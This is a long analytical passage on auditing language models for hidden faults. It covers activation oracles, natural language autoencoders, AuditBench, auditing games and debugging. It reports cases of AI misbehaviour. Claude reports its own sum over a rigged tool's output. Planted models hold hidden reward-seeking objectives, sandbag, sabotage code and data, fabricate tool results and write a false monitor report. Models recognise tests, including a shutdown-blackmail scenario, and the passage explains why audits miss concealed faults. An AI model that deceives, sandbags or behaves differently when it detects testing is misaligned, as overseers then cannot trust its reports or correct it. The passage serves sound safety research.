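In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used an attribution graph to explain why Claude Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's output. They gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and told it to use a calculating tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91", active while the model read the question, outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" on the tool's output. The model had worked out the answer in advance and then given its own result instead of the tool's. An advice line that relied on a conventional calculator for the savings rules could fail in the same way, and its callers would have no reason to suspect it.

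### Activation oracles

A researcher can use an activation oracle to ask questions in English about a model's activations. The oracle is a copy of that model fine-tuned to accept activations as part of its input. The researcher runs the target model on some text, records activations, and inserts them into a prompt for the oracle along with a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The oracle then writes an answer.

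In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about the instructions a model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the oracle to predict the words before or after the recorded activations. The team then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word but never said it, and the oracle named the word in 21% of attempts, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. The word does not appear in the prompt, so reading the prompt is not enough to succeed at this task.

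In many other uses, an oracle may only be reading the prompt. An activation contains a lot of information about the surrounding text, so an oracle can reconstruct that text and answer from it, as anyone with the transcript could. Researchers call this text inversion. Karvonen and colleagues tested for it by teaching models facts about 100 fictional people, then recording activations from prompts that contained only a name. The oracles for open models gave the right favourite food, sport or other detail about 14% of the time, up from about 5% without oracle training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The oracles therefore recovered some information that came from the models' weights, but most of their answers were wrong.

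Karvonen and colleagues did not train the oracles to express uncertainty, so the oracles often answer even when they have little evidence. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues improved the training in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) but still found frequent hallucination. They got more reliable answers by sampling ten answers to each question and keeping an answer only if at least eight samples agreed. On a secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the items still had an answer.

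In one test, the researchers asked the original oracle whether a model was being sycophantic. It nearly always answered "No", so it was right only half the time, no better than chance. Yet the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" were informative. When the researchers compared a random sycophantic example with a random non-sycophantic one, the sycophantic example had the higher score for "Yes" about 83% of the time. An operator of the advice line who asked the question in plain English and read only the answer would have concluded that the model was not sycophantic.

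### How a natural language autoencoder works

A question can suggest its own answer, so a tool that describes an activation without needing a question would be useful. Anthropic published such a tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), in May 2026. It has the same general structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it encodes the activation as a passage of English.

An NLA has two parts, both of which begin as copies of the target model. The activation verbaliser (AV) receives an activation h, which researchers insert where the model would normally receive a word, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The activation reconstructor (AR) receives only the paragraphs and produces a new vector ĥ. Training aims to make ĥ as close as possible to h by minimising the loss

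L = E‖h − ĥ‖², where ĥ = AR(AV(h)).

The double bars with the exponent mean subtracting one vector from the other, squaring each difference and adding up the squares. E means the average over many activations and over the different texts the verbaliser might write for each. Training adjusts the reconstructor's weights directly to reduce the error. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that led to better reconstructions.

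Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average of all the activations. A system that ignored its input and always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. A score of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% of what it would be with the average as a constant guess.

Untrained copies of the model write nonsense when they receive an activation in place of a word, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbaliser and reconstructor on descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude read snippets of text and described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbaliser was trained to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This brought the fraction of variance explained to 0.3–0.4, and training on the loss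 then raised it to 0.6–0.8.

An NLA requires a lot of computation because it generates about 500 tokens for each activation it describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. An authority that rents its model would also have to ask the developer to run the NLA. Developers have still found uses for NLAs, which have helped automated agents investigate models with implanted faults and led researchers to faulty training data.

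### Why the text need not be true

The loss compares the original activation with the reconstructed one and does not measure whether the text is true. Any text that lets the reconstructor rebuild the activation scores well, even if it is unreadable. In early runs without the warm start, some NLAs produced garbled text while the fraction of variance explained went up. NLA explanations read like fluent English because the verbaliser began by imitating Claude's descriptions and because training penalises it for moving too far from that style.

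False statements remain in explanations because they can still help the reconstructor recover the right activation. If a text concerns Korean royal records, an explanation might mention a king who doesn't appear in it, and this can help because the king belongs to the right subject. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such statements confabulations. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the explanations were right about general topics roughly 64% of the time, but about specific quotations or numbers only 24% of the time.

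A small experiment suggests that the reconstructor does not reliably catch these errors. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the reconstructor of one published NLA to judge which of two descriptions fitted an activation better. It picked the right description over one of a different activation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a copy of the right description with one claim made false, it picked the original only 60.2% of the time. That result is compatible with guessing, given 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. Denamganaï also treated the NLA's own text as the true description, although it may have contained errors. The experiment needs repeating on other models.

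Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from an explanation damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones, but the effect was weak and not dependable in any single case. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read NLA explanations for recurring themes and try to confirm anything important by another method.

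All these measurements concern claims about the input text, because researchers can check those by reading the text. The claims that matter most for safety are about the model, for instance that it is hiding something, and researchers have no transcript to check those against. Nobody has measured whether NLAs are more or less accurate about the model than about the text.

### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

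Researchers can test such a claim by changing the explanation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model usually completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA explanation of the model's state at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. It also included invented phrases such as "Wearing my white jacket".

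The researchers edited the explanation by replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They ran the original and the edited text through the reconstructor and subtracted one resulting vector from the other. The difference, Δ, represented the edit as a direction among activations. They then added it to the model's real activation at the end of the line,

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖,

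where α controls the strength of the change relative to the size of h. Researchers call this steering. When α was large enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and its most common endings were "mouse" and "house".

Steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Fully replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the plan might be spread over several tokens or matter more at a layer other than the one the NLA describes, which is about two-thirds of the way through the model.

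The experiment shows that the activation at the end of the first line influences the rhyme, and that the reconstructor can turn an English edit into an effective change. It is weaker evidence that the model had a plan in the ordinary sense, because the edit contained the word "mouse" and the steering might just have made that word more likely.

A further experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but included a line of code indicating that even numbers earned a reward, and the model nearly always gave an even number. They then edited the explanation to say that even numbers were penalised. Steering the model with this edit made odd answers much more common, although the edit mentioned no particular number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the steered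 state could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, since either would respond to steering in the same way. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

The most important use of NLAs so far is detecting evaluation awareness, which is when a model internally represents that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and gave ethical reasons. Its written reasoning did not mention a test, but the NLA explanations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

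Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this across many tests by picking 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and having another model grade the NLA explanations. They counted a response as aware if any of the 50 explanations referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a rate of 16% in a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. In the destructive-actions test, the model never mentioned a test in its output. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations on Claude's website. It was above 5% in ten of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model's output never mentioned a test.

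Nobody can observe what the model represents without such tools, so the researchers had no correct answer to compare these figures with. They changed things that ought to affect evaluation awareness and checked whether the measurement changed too. They compared tests with real use. They steered the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested, and the measured rate rose or fell accordingly in all six evaluations they tried. They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, for example by turning an exam-style chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The measured rate fell or stayed the same in all 11, though some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

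Šekrst and Geld object that these checks show only that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use. That state could represent artificial wording or an exam format. The steering check is also less independent than it looks, since adding a "this is a test" direction to an activation would probably put the word "test" into the activation's description even if the model's behaviour didn't change. The absolute figures may also be unreliable, because counting a response as aware if any of 50 explanations mentions a test is an arbitrary rule, and in the blackmail test the NLA detected less awareness than the model openly expressed.

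For someone who relies on behavioural tests, whether the model's behaviour depends on the state matters more than whether the state is a belief or a reaction to exam-style wording. The NLA measurements do not establish this dependence, but there is some evidence of it from other models. The Decoder describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which covert misbehaviour became more common when researchers removed remarks about being tested from models' chains of thought, and less common when they added such remarks.

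Suppose the model on the advice line passes 1,000 test conversations, but recognised 260 of them as tests and behaved well in those for that reason. Only the other 740 then count as evidence, and the bound on the failure rate rises from about three in a thousand to about four. The loss is more serious than that small change suggests if the 260 aren't a random selection, and they probably aren't. Staff may find it hard to write a convincing suicidal caller, and if the model recognised every such test, the results would contain no evidence about how it treats real suicidal callers.

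### What the November 2026 evaluation found

The case studies so far came mostly from the team that invented NLAs. In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing, who also have ties to Anthropic, published a more systematic evaluation, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, and designed tests that resemble an auditor's work.

One group of tests concerned latent knowledge, information that a model has but cannot report. Bazzani and Mossing collected blog posts, extracts from old books, and essays by people learning English. They asked Qwen to name the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's native language, using 32 wordings of the question, and they excluded any text that stated the answer. Under almost every wording, Qwen did better when given NLA descriptions of its own activations than when given the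 text itself.

This is good evidence that activations contain information a model's answers do not reveal. On the advice line, the authority might learn that the model had inferred which callers were not native speakers. But it would still not know whether that inference changed the advice they got. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) makes the same distinction by defining a claim as faithful if it is true of the activation and grounded in it, regardless of what the model computes afterward.

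For the fabrication test, Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen 62 clerical tasks that were impossible because a tool was broken, and kept those where it reliably invented a result without admitting it. Some NLA descriptions of the invented passages contained phrases like "mock license records". Honest transcripts triggered false alarms about 1% of the time. But the results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare versions of the NLA.

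The researchers also tried to reduce confabulation. After normal training, they added 50 rounds in which a second model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate, and most other abilities did not suffer. The timing mattered a great deal, because a version that received the reward throughout its training made fewer errors by saying less. An ordinary NLA described an announcement from Cornell's Korean programme as coming from "UC Berkeley" and promoting a club at "Loyola Chicago", while the version rewarded throughout wrote of an "academic event" in a "likely university setting". Even when added after normal training, the reward covered only claims that the second model could check against the text or its likely continuation, and ignored claims about the inner state of the model being studied.

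Training for longer did not reliably help either. All the scores that Bazzani and Mossing tracked improved during the first 100 rounds, but some then stopped improving and others got worse, even as the reconstructions became more accurate. The NLAs became worse at revealing a book's period and how Qwen had solved mathematics problems. One likely reason is that the descriptions have limited space, and training fills it with whatever helps rebuild the activation, which may matter little to an auditor. A developer who judged an NLA by its fraction of variance explained could therefore choose the worse tool.

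The hint-influence test most closely resembles the advice line's fault. Bazzani and Mossing showed Qwen a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to the right option, followed by one with the square next to a wrong option. Another model then read the NLA's description of the activation at the last square and judged whether the hint had caused a wrong answer or Qwen would have made the same mistake without it. An authority would want to know the same about a model that had agreed with a mistaken caller. Scores on this test did not improve after the first 100 rounds, and none of the changes to the method raised them. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. They cite an experiment in which several white-box tools, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting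 whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

To score the test, Bazzani and Mossing needed to know which answers the hint had influenced. They removed the hint and asked Qwen again, which doesn't require access to the activations.

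## How often audits find hidden faults

A tool can describe an activation correctly without revealing whether the model has a fault. The authority would learn more from an audit of the whole model, meaning a search for faults that its developers did not intend or do not know of. But it would also need to know how often audits succeed, and audits of ordinary models cannot show that because nobody has a complete list of the faults to check the results against. If the auditors find nothing, the model may be sound or they may have missed something.

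### Why researchers plant faults

Researchers get round this problem by deliberately training an unwanted behaviour into a model and asking auditors to find it. Because the researchers know what the behaviour is, they can score each audit and compare tools.

A publisher could test a proofreader in the same way by adding 100 mistakes to a manuscript. Suppose the proofreader catches 58 of them and 29 of the author's own. The publisher might conclude that she catches 58% of all mistakes, so the author made about 50 and 21 remain. This works only if the planted mistakes are as hard to spot as the author's. If the publisher planted misspellings and the author got dates wrong, the 58% doesn't measure how well the proofreader catches wrong dates.

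Planted faults may well be easier to find than those that arise by accident. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers plant faults by narrow fine-tuning, which changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internal representations. The sycophancy on the advice line would have built up from thousands of ratings, mixed in with everything else the model was learning, and might leave no such trace.

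The way researchers plant a fault also affects the score. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes a test with biases planted in medical models. The more readily a model stated its bias, the more successful an automated auditor tended to be at finding it by black-box methods (a correlation of 0.79). Among models with a gender bias, one interpretability tool revealed less about the bias in those that had kept more of the original model's conversational quality. A commercial developer would be unlikely to release a model that had become visibly worse at conversation, so clumsily planted faults probably make audits look better than they are.

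Failures in tests with planted faults are more informative than successes. An auditor who misses a crudely planted fault would probably miss subtler ones, but an auditor who finds it may have succeeded only because that fault was easy to find.

### The 2025 auditing game

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues ran a contest in which four teams of researchers tried to find a model's hidden objective. Three of the teams found it.

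The model was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. It had learned from an invented academic study that reward models, the automated raters developers use in fine-tuning, share 52 biases. Some were harmless, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate, but one was scoring answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. The model acted on most of these supposed biases because its hidden objective was to get high scores from the rater. The goal of the game was to find this common cause, since an auditor who noticed only the chocolate would have no reason to check what the model told people with chest pain.

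A success rate of three out of four is encouraging, but it comes from only four teams auditing one model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that earlier success on this model depended crucially on access to its training data, which a developer can give its auditors but an authority that rents a model usually can't.

The teams also could not play again once they knew the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the teams with an AI agent that could play repeatedly with no memory of earlier attempts. The agent could converse with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It won the game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early guesses, and when the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. That figure may be too high for new cases, because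 the researchers developed the agent on the same model they tested it on.

### Natural language autoencoders on the same model

In 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited this model again using natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into English. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the 2025 game. Anthropic reports that without access to the training data, auditors with NLAs found the hidden objective between 12% and 15% of the time. Without NLAs they found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

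In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and ran the NLA on the answer. The output included some descriptions of the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases. The NLA's own training text did not include the invented study, though the NLA started as a copy of the model trained on it. This is an advance for auditors, because an accidental fault may not come from any one document they could search for.

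Most of the audits still failed, and the researchers had some help that auditors of an unknown fault would lack, because they trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned some of the individual biases but not the idea that connected them. The researchers also changed the grading rules to credit evidence from inside the model, since they thought the 2025 rules had undervalued it. The change was reasonable, but it favoured the tool they were testing.

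The similar results for the 2025 agent (13%) and the 2026 agents (12–15%) don't show a lack of progress, because the underlying models, the software and the access to data were all different.

Agents that could search all of the model's training data did worse than agents that could search only the text from its initial training. The agents with full access assumed that the problem had started in fine-tuning and mostly searched there, but the invented study was in the initial training text.

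### AuditBench

One model is a poor basis for estimating how often audits succeed, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation. Others, such as a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of inventing citations about AI safety, appear only when the right subject comes up. All the models had also been through milder or stronger training that made them less likely to confess.

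The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It was told to look for a planted behaviour but not which one. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if another model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues tried 13 sets of tools and ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set, for a total of 11,648 audits.

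In every run, the agent could chat with the model and set its standing instructions. Three of the additional black-box tools work because an assistant is still a program that continues text. With text completion, the agent supplies raw text outside any conversation and the model continues it. With user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer.

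| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success across the 56 models |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with a second model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a second model writing many prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing many prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
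| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The 58.0% figure combines very different results from two kinds of model. Half of the models had learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and half from example conversations that demonstrated it. On the models trained from documents, the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own fault may reproduce parts of them when an auditor gives it raw text to continue. Real developers do not write documents about faults they have not noticed, so this success may be weak evidence of how well the tool would work in an ordinary audit.

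The models trained from demonstrations were harder to audit. For those more strongly trained not to confess, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone, and nine of the 12 tools lowered it.

White-box tools helped most on the easiest group of models, which were trained from documents and had the milder training against confession. On these models, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On comparable models trained from demonstrations, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models with the stronger training against confession, agents with white-box tools did slightly worse on average than agents that could only chat.

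Individual faults could be exceptions. One model trained on documents was biased against AI regulation, and the agent found this bias in one of 16 attempts by chatting with the model. With a sparse autoencoder, which lists concepts present in the model's activations, the agent succeeded eight times, because the list included features about regulation that helped it choose what to ask. With an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations, it succeeded 14 times. But it succeeded 15 times with each of two black-box tools.

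In another case, the planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treat everybody else normally. No white-box tool helped. When the agent had the model write users' messages, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated these users with how it treated others.

### The advice line's fault in AuditBench

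One of the 14 behaviours, "defer to users", is similar to the fault on the advice line. Models with this behaviour agree with people who are wrong, whether the error is mild or glaring. The agent chatted with these models and identified the behaviour in 17 of 64 runs, or 27%.

The agent did much better when it could read the results from Petri, which holds long conversations with a model and reports anything that looks worrying. It then identified the fault in 41 of 64 runs, or 64%. Deference may take several exchanges to appear, for instance when a caller repeats a mistaken belief after the model has corrected it. For a behaviour concerning animal welfare, however, the agent succeeded in 60 of 64 runs without Petri's results and in only 37 with them.

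Once the authority suspected sycophancy, it could probably do better than both figures by asking paired questions that state opposite beliefs. The agent in AuditBench had to think of the fault as well as confirm it, so its results better indicate how well the authority would find a fault nobody had considered.

### Why good evidence did not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent by having another model judge whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but did not make the agent more successful. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

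The agent never used the text-completion tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without a second model. With this version of the tool, the agent found only about 15% of the document-trained faults that it found reliably with the version that had a second model. Using the tool well required trying many different prompts, and the agent tended to give up early.

Tools could also mislead the agent. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to misconduct they had no tendency to commit, and the agent spent its time on the false confessions. Petri's standard tests are largely about opportunities for sabotage. Agents that read Petri's results asked the model roughly a third as many questions as agents without them, and often asked about ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation.

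The agent did not always guess correctly, even when it had relevant evidence. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing programs that gave the expected test answers without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the format of programming competitions, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became increasingly excitable during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

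These weaknesses are partly those of one small model, and a more capable investigator might use the same tools better. People can also miss evidence, especially when an audit produces more than they can read. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of Anthropic's audit on five models. Three were saboteurs that deleted data or damaged code while working on Anthropic's projects and had not been trained to conceal it. The audit generated about 2,100 conversations.

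The automated auditor's overall report identified only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had collected clear evidence against the other two, including their statements that they intended sabotage, and its summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged this evidence. But the evidence did not show up in the overall report or the average scores, because all five models misbehaved in other ways. A researcher who read the highest-scoring conversations identified all three saboteurs within the two hours allowed.

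### Audits of models without a planted fault

An audit's success rate means little without its false-alarm rate, the share of sound models it flags, because an audit that flagged every model would catch every faulty one. The main results of AuditBench do not include a false-alarm rate. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and the agent submitted ten guesses about each. It would presumably also submit ten guesses about a sound model, and someone would have to investigate them all to show they were wrong.

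Treutlein and colleagues included two models that had not been trained to sabotage. Their auditor, who did not know which models these were, put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the saboteurs and below 50% for each of the other two. Neither of those two was entirely free of suspicion. One of them, acting as a monitor, had written a clearly false and misleading report, which the auditors would have followed up in a real audit. Two such models are too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of zero from a rate of one in three.

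Auditors did much worse in a contest to detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. *Auditing games for sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how they examined two models that sandbagged and three that didn't. Using black-box techniques and probes for deception, they classified one of the five correctly. When they could also fine-tune the models, they classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. If the auditors gave a verdict on every model, then without fine-tuning they must have wrongly classified at least two of the three normal models as sandbagging.

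The UK's AI Security Institute concluded that the contest had not produced a complete solution for detecting sandbagging. White-box methods were useful but could be fragile and could easily give misleading results.

### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose the authority thinks before the audit that there is a 10% chance its model has a serious fault. Suppose also that the audit detects 58% of faults, the best average in AuditBench, and raises a false alarm on 20% of sound models. The 20% is an assumption, since there are too few published results to give a dependable figure.

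Imagine 1,000 such models. A hundred have a fault, and the audit flags 58 of them and misses 42. Of the 900 sound models, it flags 180 and clears 720. The authority with a clean result therefore has one of 762 cleared models, 42 of which have a fault:

P(fault | clean) = 42 / (42 + 720) ≈ 5.5%.

For an authority whose model the audit has flagged,

P(fault | alarm) = 58 / (58 + 180) ≈ 24%.

A clean audit roughly halves the chance of a fault, and about three in four alarms are false. A clean result is weak evidence that there is no fault, mainly because the audit misses so many faults. Eliminating false alarms would make an alarm conclusive, but it would lower the chance of a fault after a clean audit only from 5.5% to 4.5%. To lower that chance to 1% with the same false-alarm rate, the audit would have to detect about 93% of faults.

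The 58% is also a generous figure for the authority to use. It includes the models trained from documents, on which the best tool did unusually well. The agent knew there was something to find and could be wrong nine times out of ten without penalty. The researchers had also used 12 of the 56 models while developing their tools. On the hardest group, models trained from demonstrations with the stronger training against confession, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. An audit that detected only that share of faults and still flagged 20% of sound models would be close to useless, because a clean result would lower the chance of a fault only from 10% to 9.8%.

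Better investigators could raise these rates, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect further work on the agent to do so. But the starting figure of 10% may be far too low for common faults such as sycophancy, which Sharma and colleagues found in every assistant they tested. If the authority had put the chance that its model was sycophantic at 90% before the audit, the same clean result would lower that estimate to about 83%.

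### Whether several imperfect methods add up

Nanda argued in May 2025 that no current method can reliably show that a model is free of deception. He had once accepted the argument for inspecting a model's internals, that a deceptive model would find it harder to fake its internal processes than its answers. He now objects that people who make this argument hold black-box tests to a stricter standard than interpretability.

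Examiners who find no deception in a model may have missed it, and Nanda asks whether they would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to rule that out. He thinks high reliability, loosely a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, is out of reach for systems far more capable than people, barring breakthroughs he cannot foresee, including any by AI researchers.

Nanda argues for combining several safeguards rather than dismissing audits as pointless, because methods that fail for different reasons can catch faults that the others miss.

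The arithmetic supports him if the methods fail independently. Three methods that each miss 42% of faults would all miss the same fault 0.42³ ≈ 7.4% of the time. If each also had the 20% false-alarm rate and all three found no fault, the chance of a fault in the authority's model would fall from 10% to about 1.6%. However, 49% of sound models would set off at least one alarm. Getting the chance of missing a fault below one in a thousand would take eight such methods, and 83% of sound models would then set off at least one alarm.

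But if the three methods all miss the same faults and raise the same false alarms, the second and third add nothing, and the chance stays at 5.5%. AuditBench contains examples of both situations. Petri's results helped the agent find deference to users but led it to overlook the animal-welfare behaviour. Across those two behaviours, the agent succeeded in about 60% of runs both with and without Petri's results. An auditor who used the better approach for each behaviour would have succeeded in 79%. Nobody knows in advance which approach is better, so the auditor would have to run both separately and pool the findings. Giving one agent all the tools at once risks the distraction that lowered its scores.

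On the hardest models, by contrast, nearly all the tools did badly. Running more of them would have produced several results that wrongly showed no fault, all for the same reason.

If a model can recognise tests, black-box methods are especially likely to share a weakness, because the model could behave well in every test. Evidence from the model's internals might then be the only evidence that points to a fault. Black-box tools may also lose some of their lead outside AuditBench, because developers put far more effort into polishing a commercial assistant's answers than researchers put into a test model's. But a white-box tool provides an independent check only if its errors have a different source from those of the black-box tools. An NLA that describes activations from staged conversations still depends on someone choosing the right conversations to stage.

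Combining methods is therefore most convincing for faults the model is not trying to hide, like the advice line's. Paired questions, long simulated calls and a probe for agreement would probably miss different cases, and staff could check each alarm against the benefits rules. The calculation is much less reassuring for a model that deliberately conceals a fault, because whatever helps it evade one method may also help it evade the others.

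## Tracing a fault to its cause and repairing it

An audit can find a fault in a model, but Premise 3 also requires somebody to repair it. Programmers usually do this in five steps. They reproduce the fault so that they can trigger it at will, locate the part of the program responsible, explain why it goes wrong, and fix it. Finally, they retest the program to check that the fault is gone and that the repair broke nothing else.

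Suppose the authority's old benefits calculator refuses a claimant with £9,000 in savings, although the limit is £10,000. A programmer enters the same details and gets the same refusal. He follows the calculation to the line that compares savings with the limit and finds that somebody typed the limit as £1,000. He corrects the number, then reruns the tests with applicants just below and just above the limit.

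### Searching for the faulty step

The second step is often the slowest. In 1982 the computer scientist Ehud Shapiro showed how to automate much of it with a method called algorithmic debugging, which applies to programs built from procedures that call other procedures and use their results. The debugger records every call and asks a person whether certain results are correct. If a procedure returned a wrong result even though every procedure it called returned a correct one, the bug is in that procedure.

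In the benefits calculator, the debugger might prompt the programmer to check whether £9,000 is the right total for the claimant's savings. The programmer says yes, which rules out every procedure used to calculate the total, leaving only the comparison with the limit to check. In a chain of 1,000 nested calls, the debugger can ask about a result halfway down, discard the half that can't contain the bug, and repeat. This takes about ten questions, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

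The method works only if the program has separate steps and somebody knows what each step should produce. A neural network has separate steps in the sense that each layer passes its output to the next, and researchers with white-box access can record every output exactly. But nobody designed the twentieth layer to compute anything in particular, so a person shown its several thousand numbers cannot say whether they are right and cannot begin to search for the fault.

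Researchers use features and attribution graphs to try to divide the computation into steps that a person can judge. The chain of thought is already divided into such steps, but they may not be the ones that produced the answer. The benefits rules determine the correct final answer about savings, but there are no such rules for a companion app. Conjecture plans to confine the network to small steps inside readable code, which would make Shapiro's method usable again for everything outside the network.

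Correcting the limit in the calculator changes one comparison, but each of a network's weights contributes to many behaviours, so training that removes one fault can easily create another.

### Why Claude answered English prompts in Russian

Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or another language to prompts written entirely in English. Before the model's release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to investigate this.

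One of the prompts, from a conversation that involved suicide and self-harm, mentioned vodka. To test whether the word had prompted the Russian reply, the researchers replaced it with "champagne", but the model still replied in Russian. The NLA explanations had also mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. They described the user as someone whose first language was really Russian.

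An NLA's explanations can contain made-up details, so one such explanation proves little. The researchers therefore took five conversations, in each of which the model had switched to a different language, and counted how often each language appeared in the explanations. The language of the eventual reply appeared repeatedly, well before the model began to write in it. Other foreign languages almost never appeared, so the mentions were evidently not random.

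The researchers therefore suspected the fine-tuning data. If somebody had translated prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, a model trained on the pairs would learn to guess each user's "real" language from slight cues and reply in it. The researchers searched the training data and found pairs like this.

The malformed examples are good evidence because the hypothesis was specific and the search for them could have failed. The champagne test is independent evidence, but only that the word "vodka" was not needed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report retraining the model without the malformed examples to see whether the switching stopped, or steering the activations away from "Russian speaker" to see whether the replies returned to English. A large training set contains many kinds of error, and finding a plausible cause does not show that removing it would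 fix the fault. Comparing two training runs that differed only in whether they included the malformed examples would have come much closer to settling the question.

It is also unclear how much the NLA contributed. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave two older Claude models a description of the language switching that omitted the cause, and asked each model ten times for its five best hypotheses. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked the malformed data first in nine attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked it first in three attempts and in the top three in six. Both models' training data predated the NLA research, so they could not have memorised the answer.

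The same happened with another fault that the NLA researchers had traced to training data. Opus 4.6 kept answering 48 to a mathematics problem although its own working repeatedly came to 24, apparently because it had memorised the problem with a wrong answer. Both older models included that explanation in their top three every time. The authority might therefore get a useful list of possible causes just by describing its model's fault to another model, but it would still have to find out which one was the actual cause.

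### Predicting what would have happened otherwise

Saying that a caller's opinion caused the model's answer means that the model would have answered differently without the opinion. This is a counterfactual claim, and every explanation in debugging contains one. A probe can detect the opinion in the activations, but that is not enough to show that the opinion caused the answer.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools that read activations help with such claims. They first built an automated pipeline to collect a large set of real faults with known triggers. The pipeline runs a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and a second model, the investigator, picks out unexpected behaviour. The investigator then makes several edited versions of the prompt, collects 30 new responses to each, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

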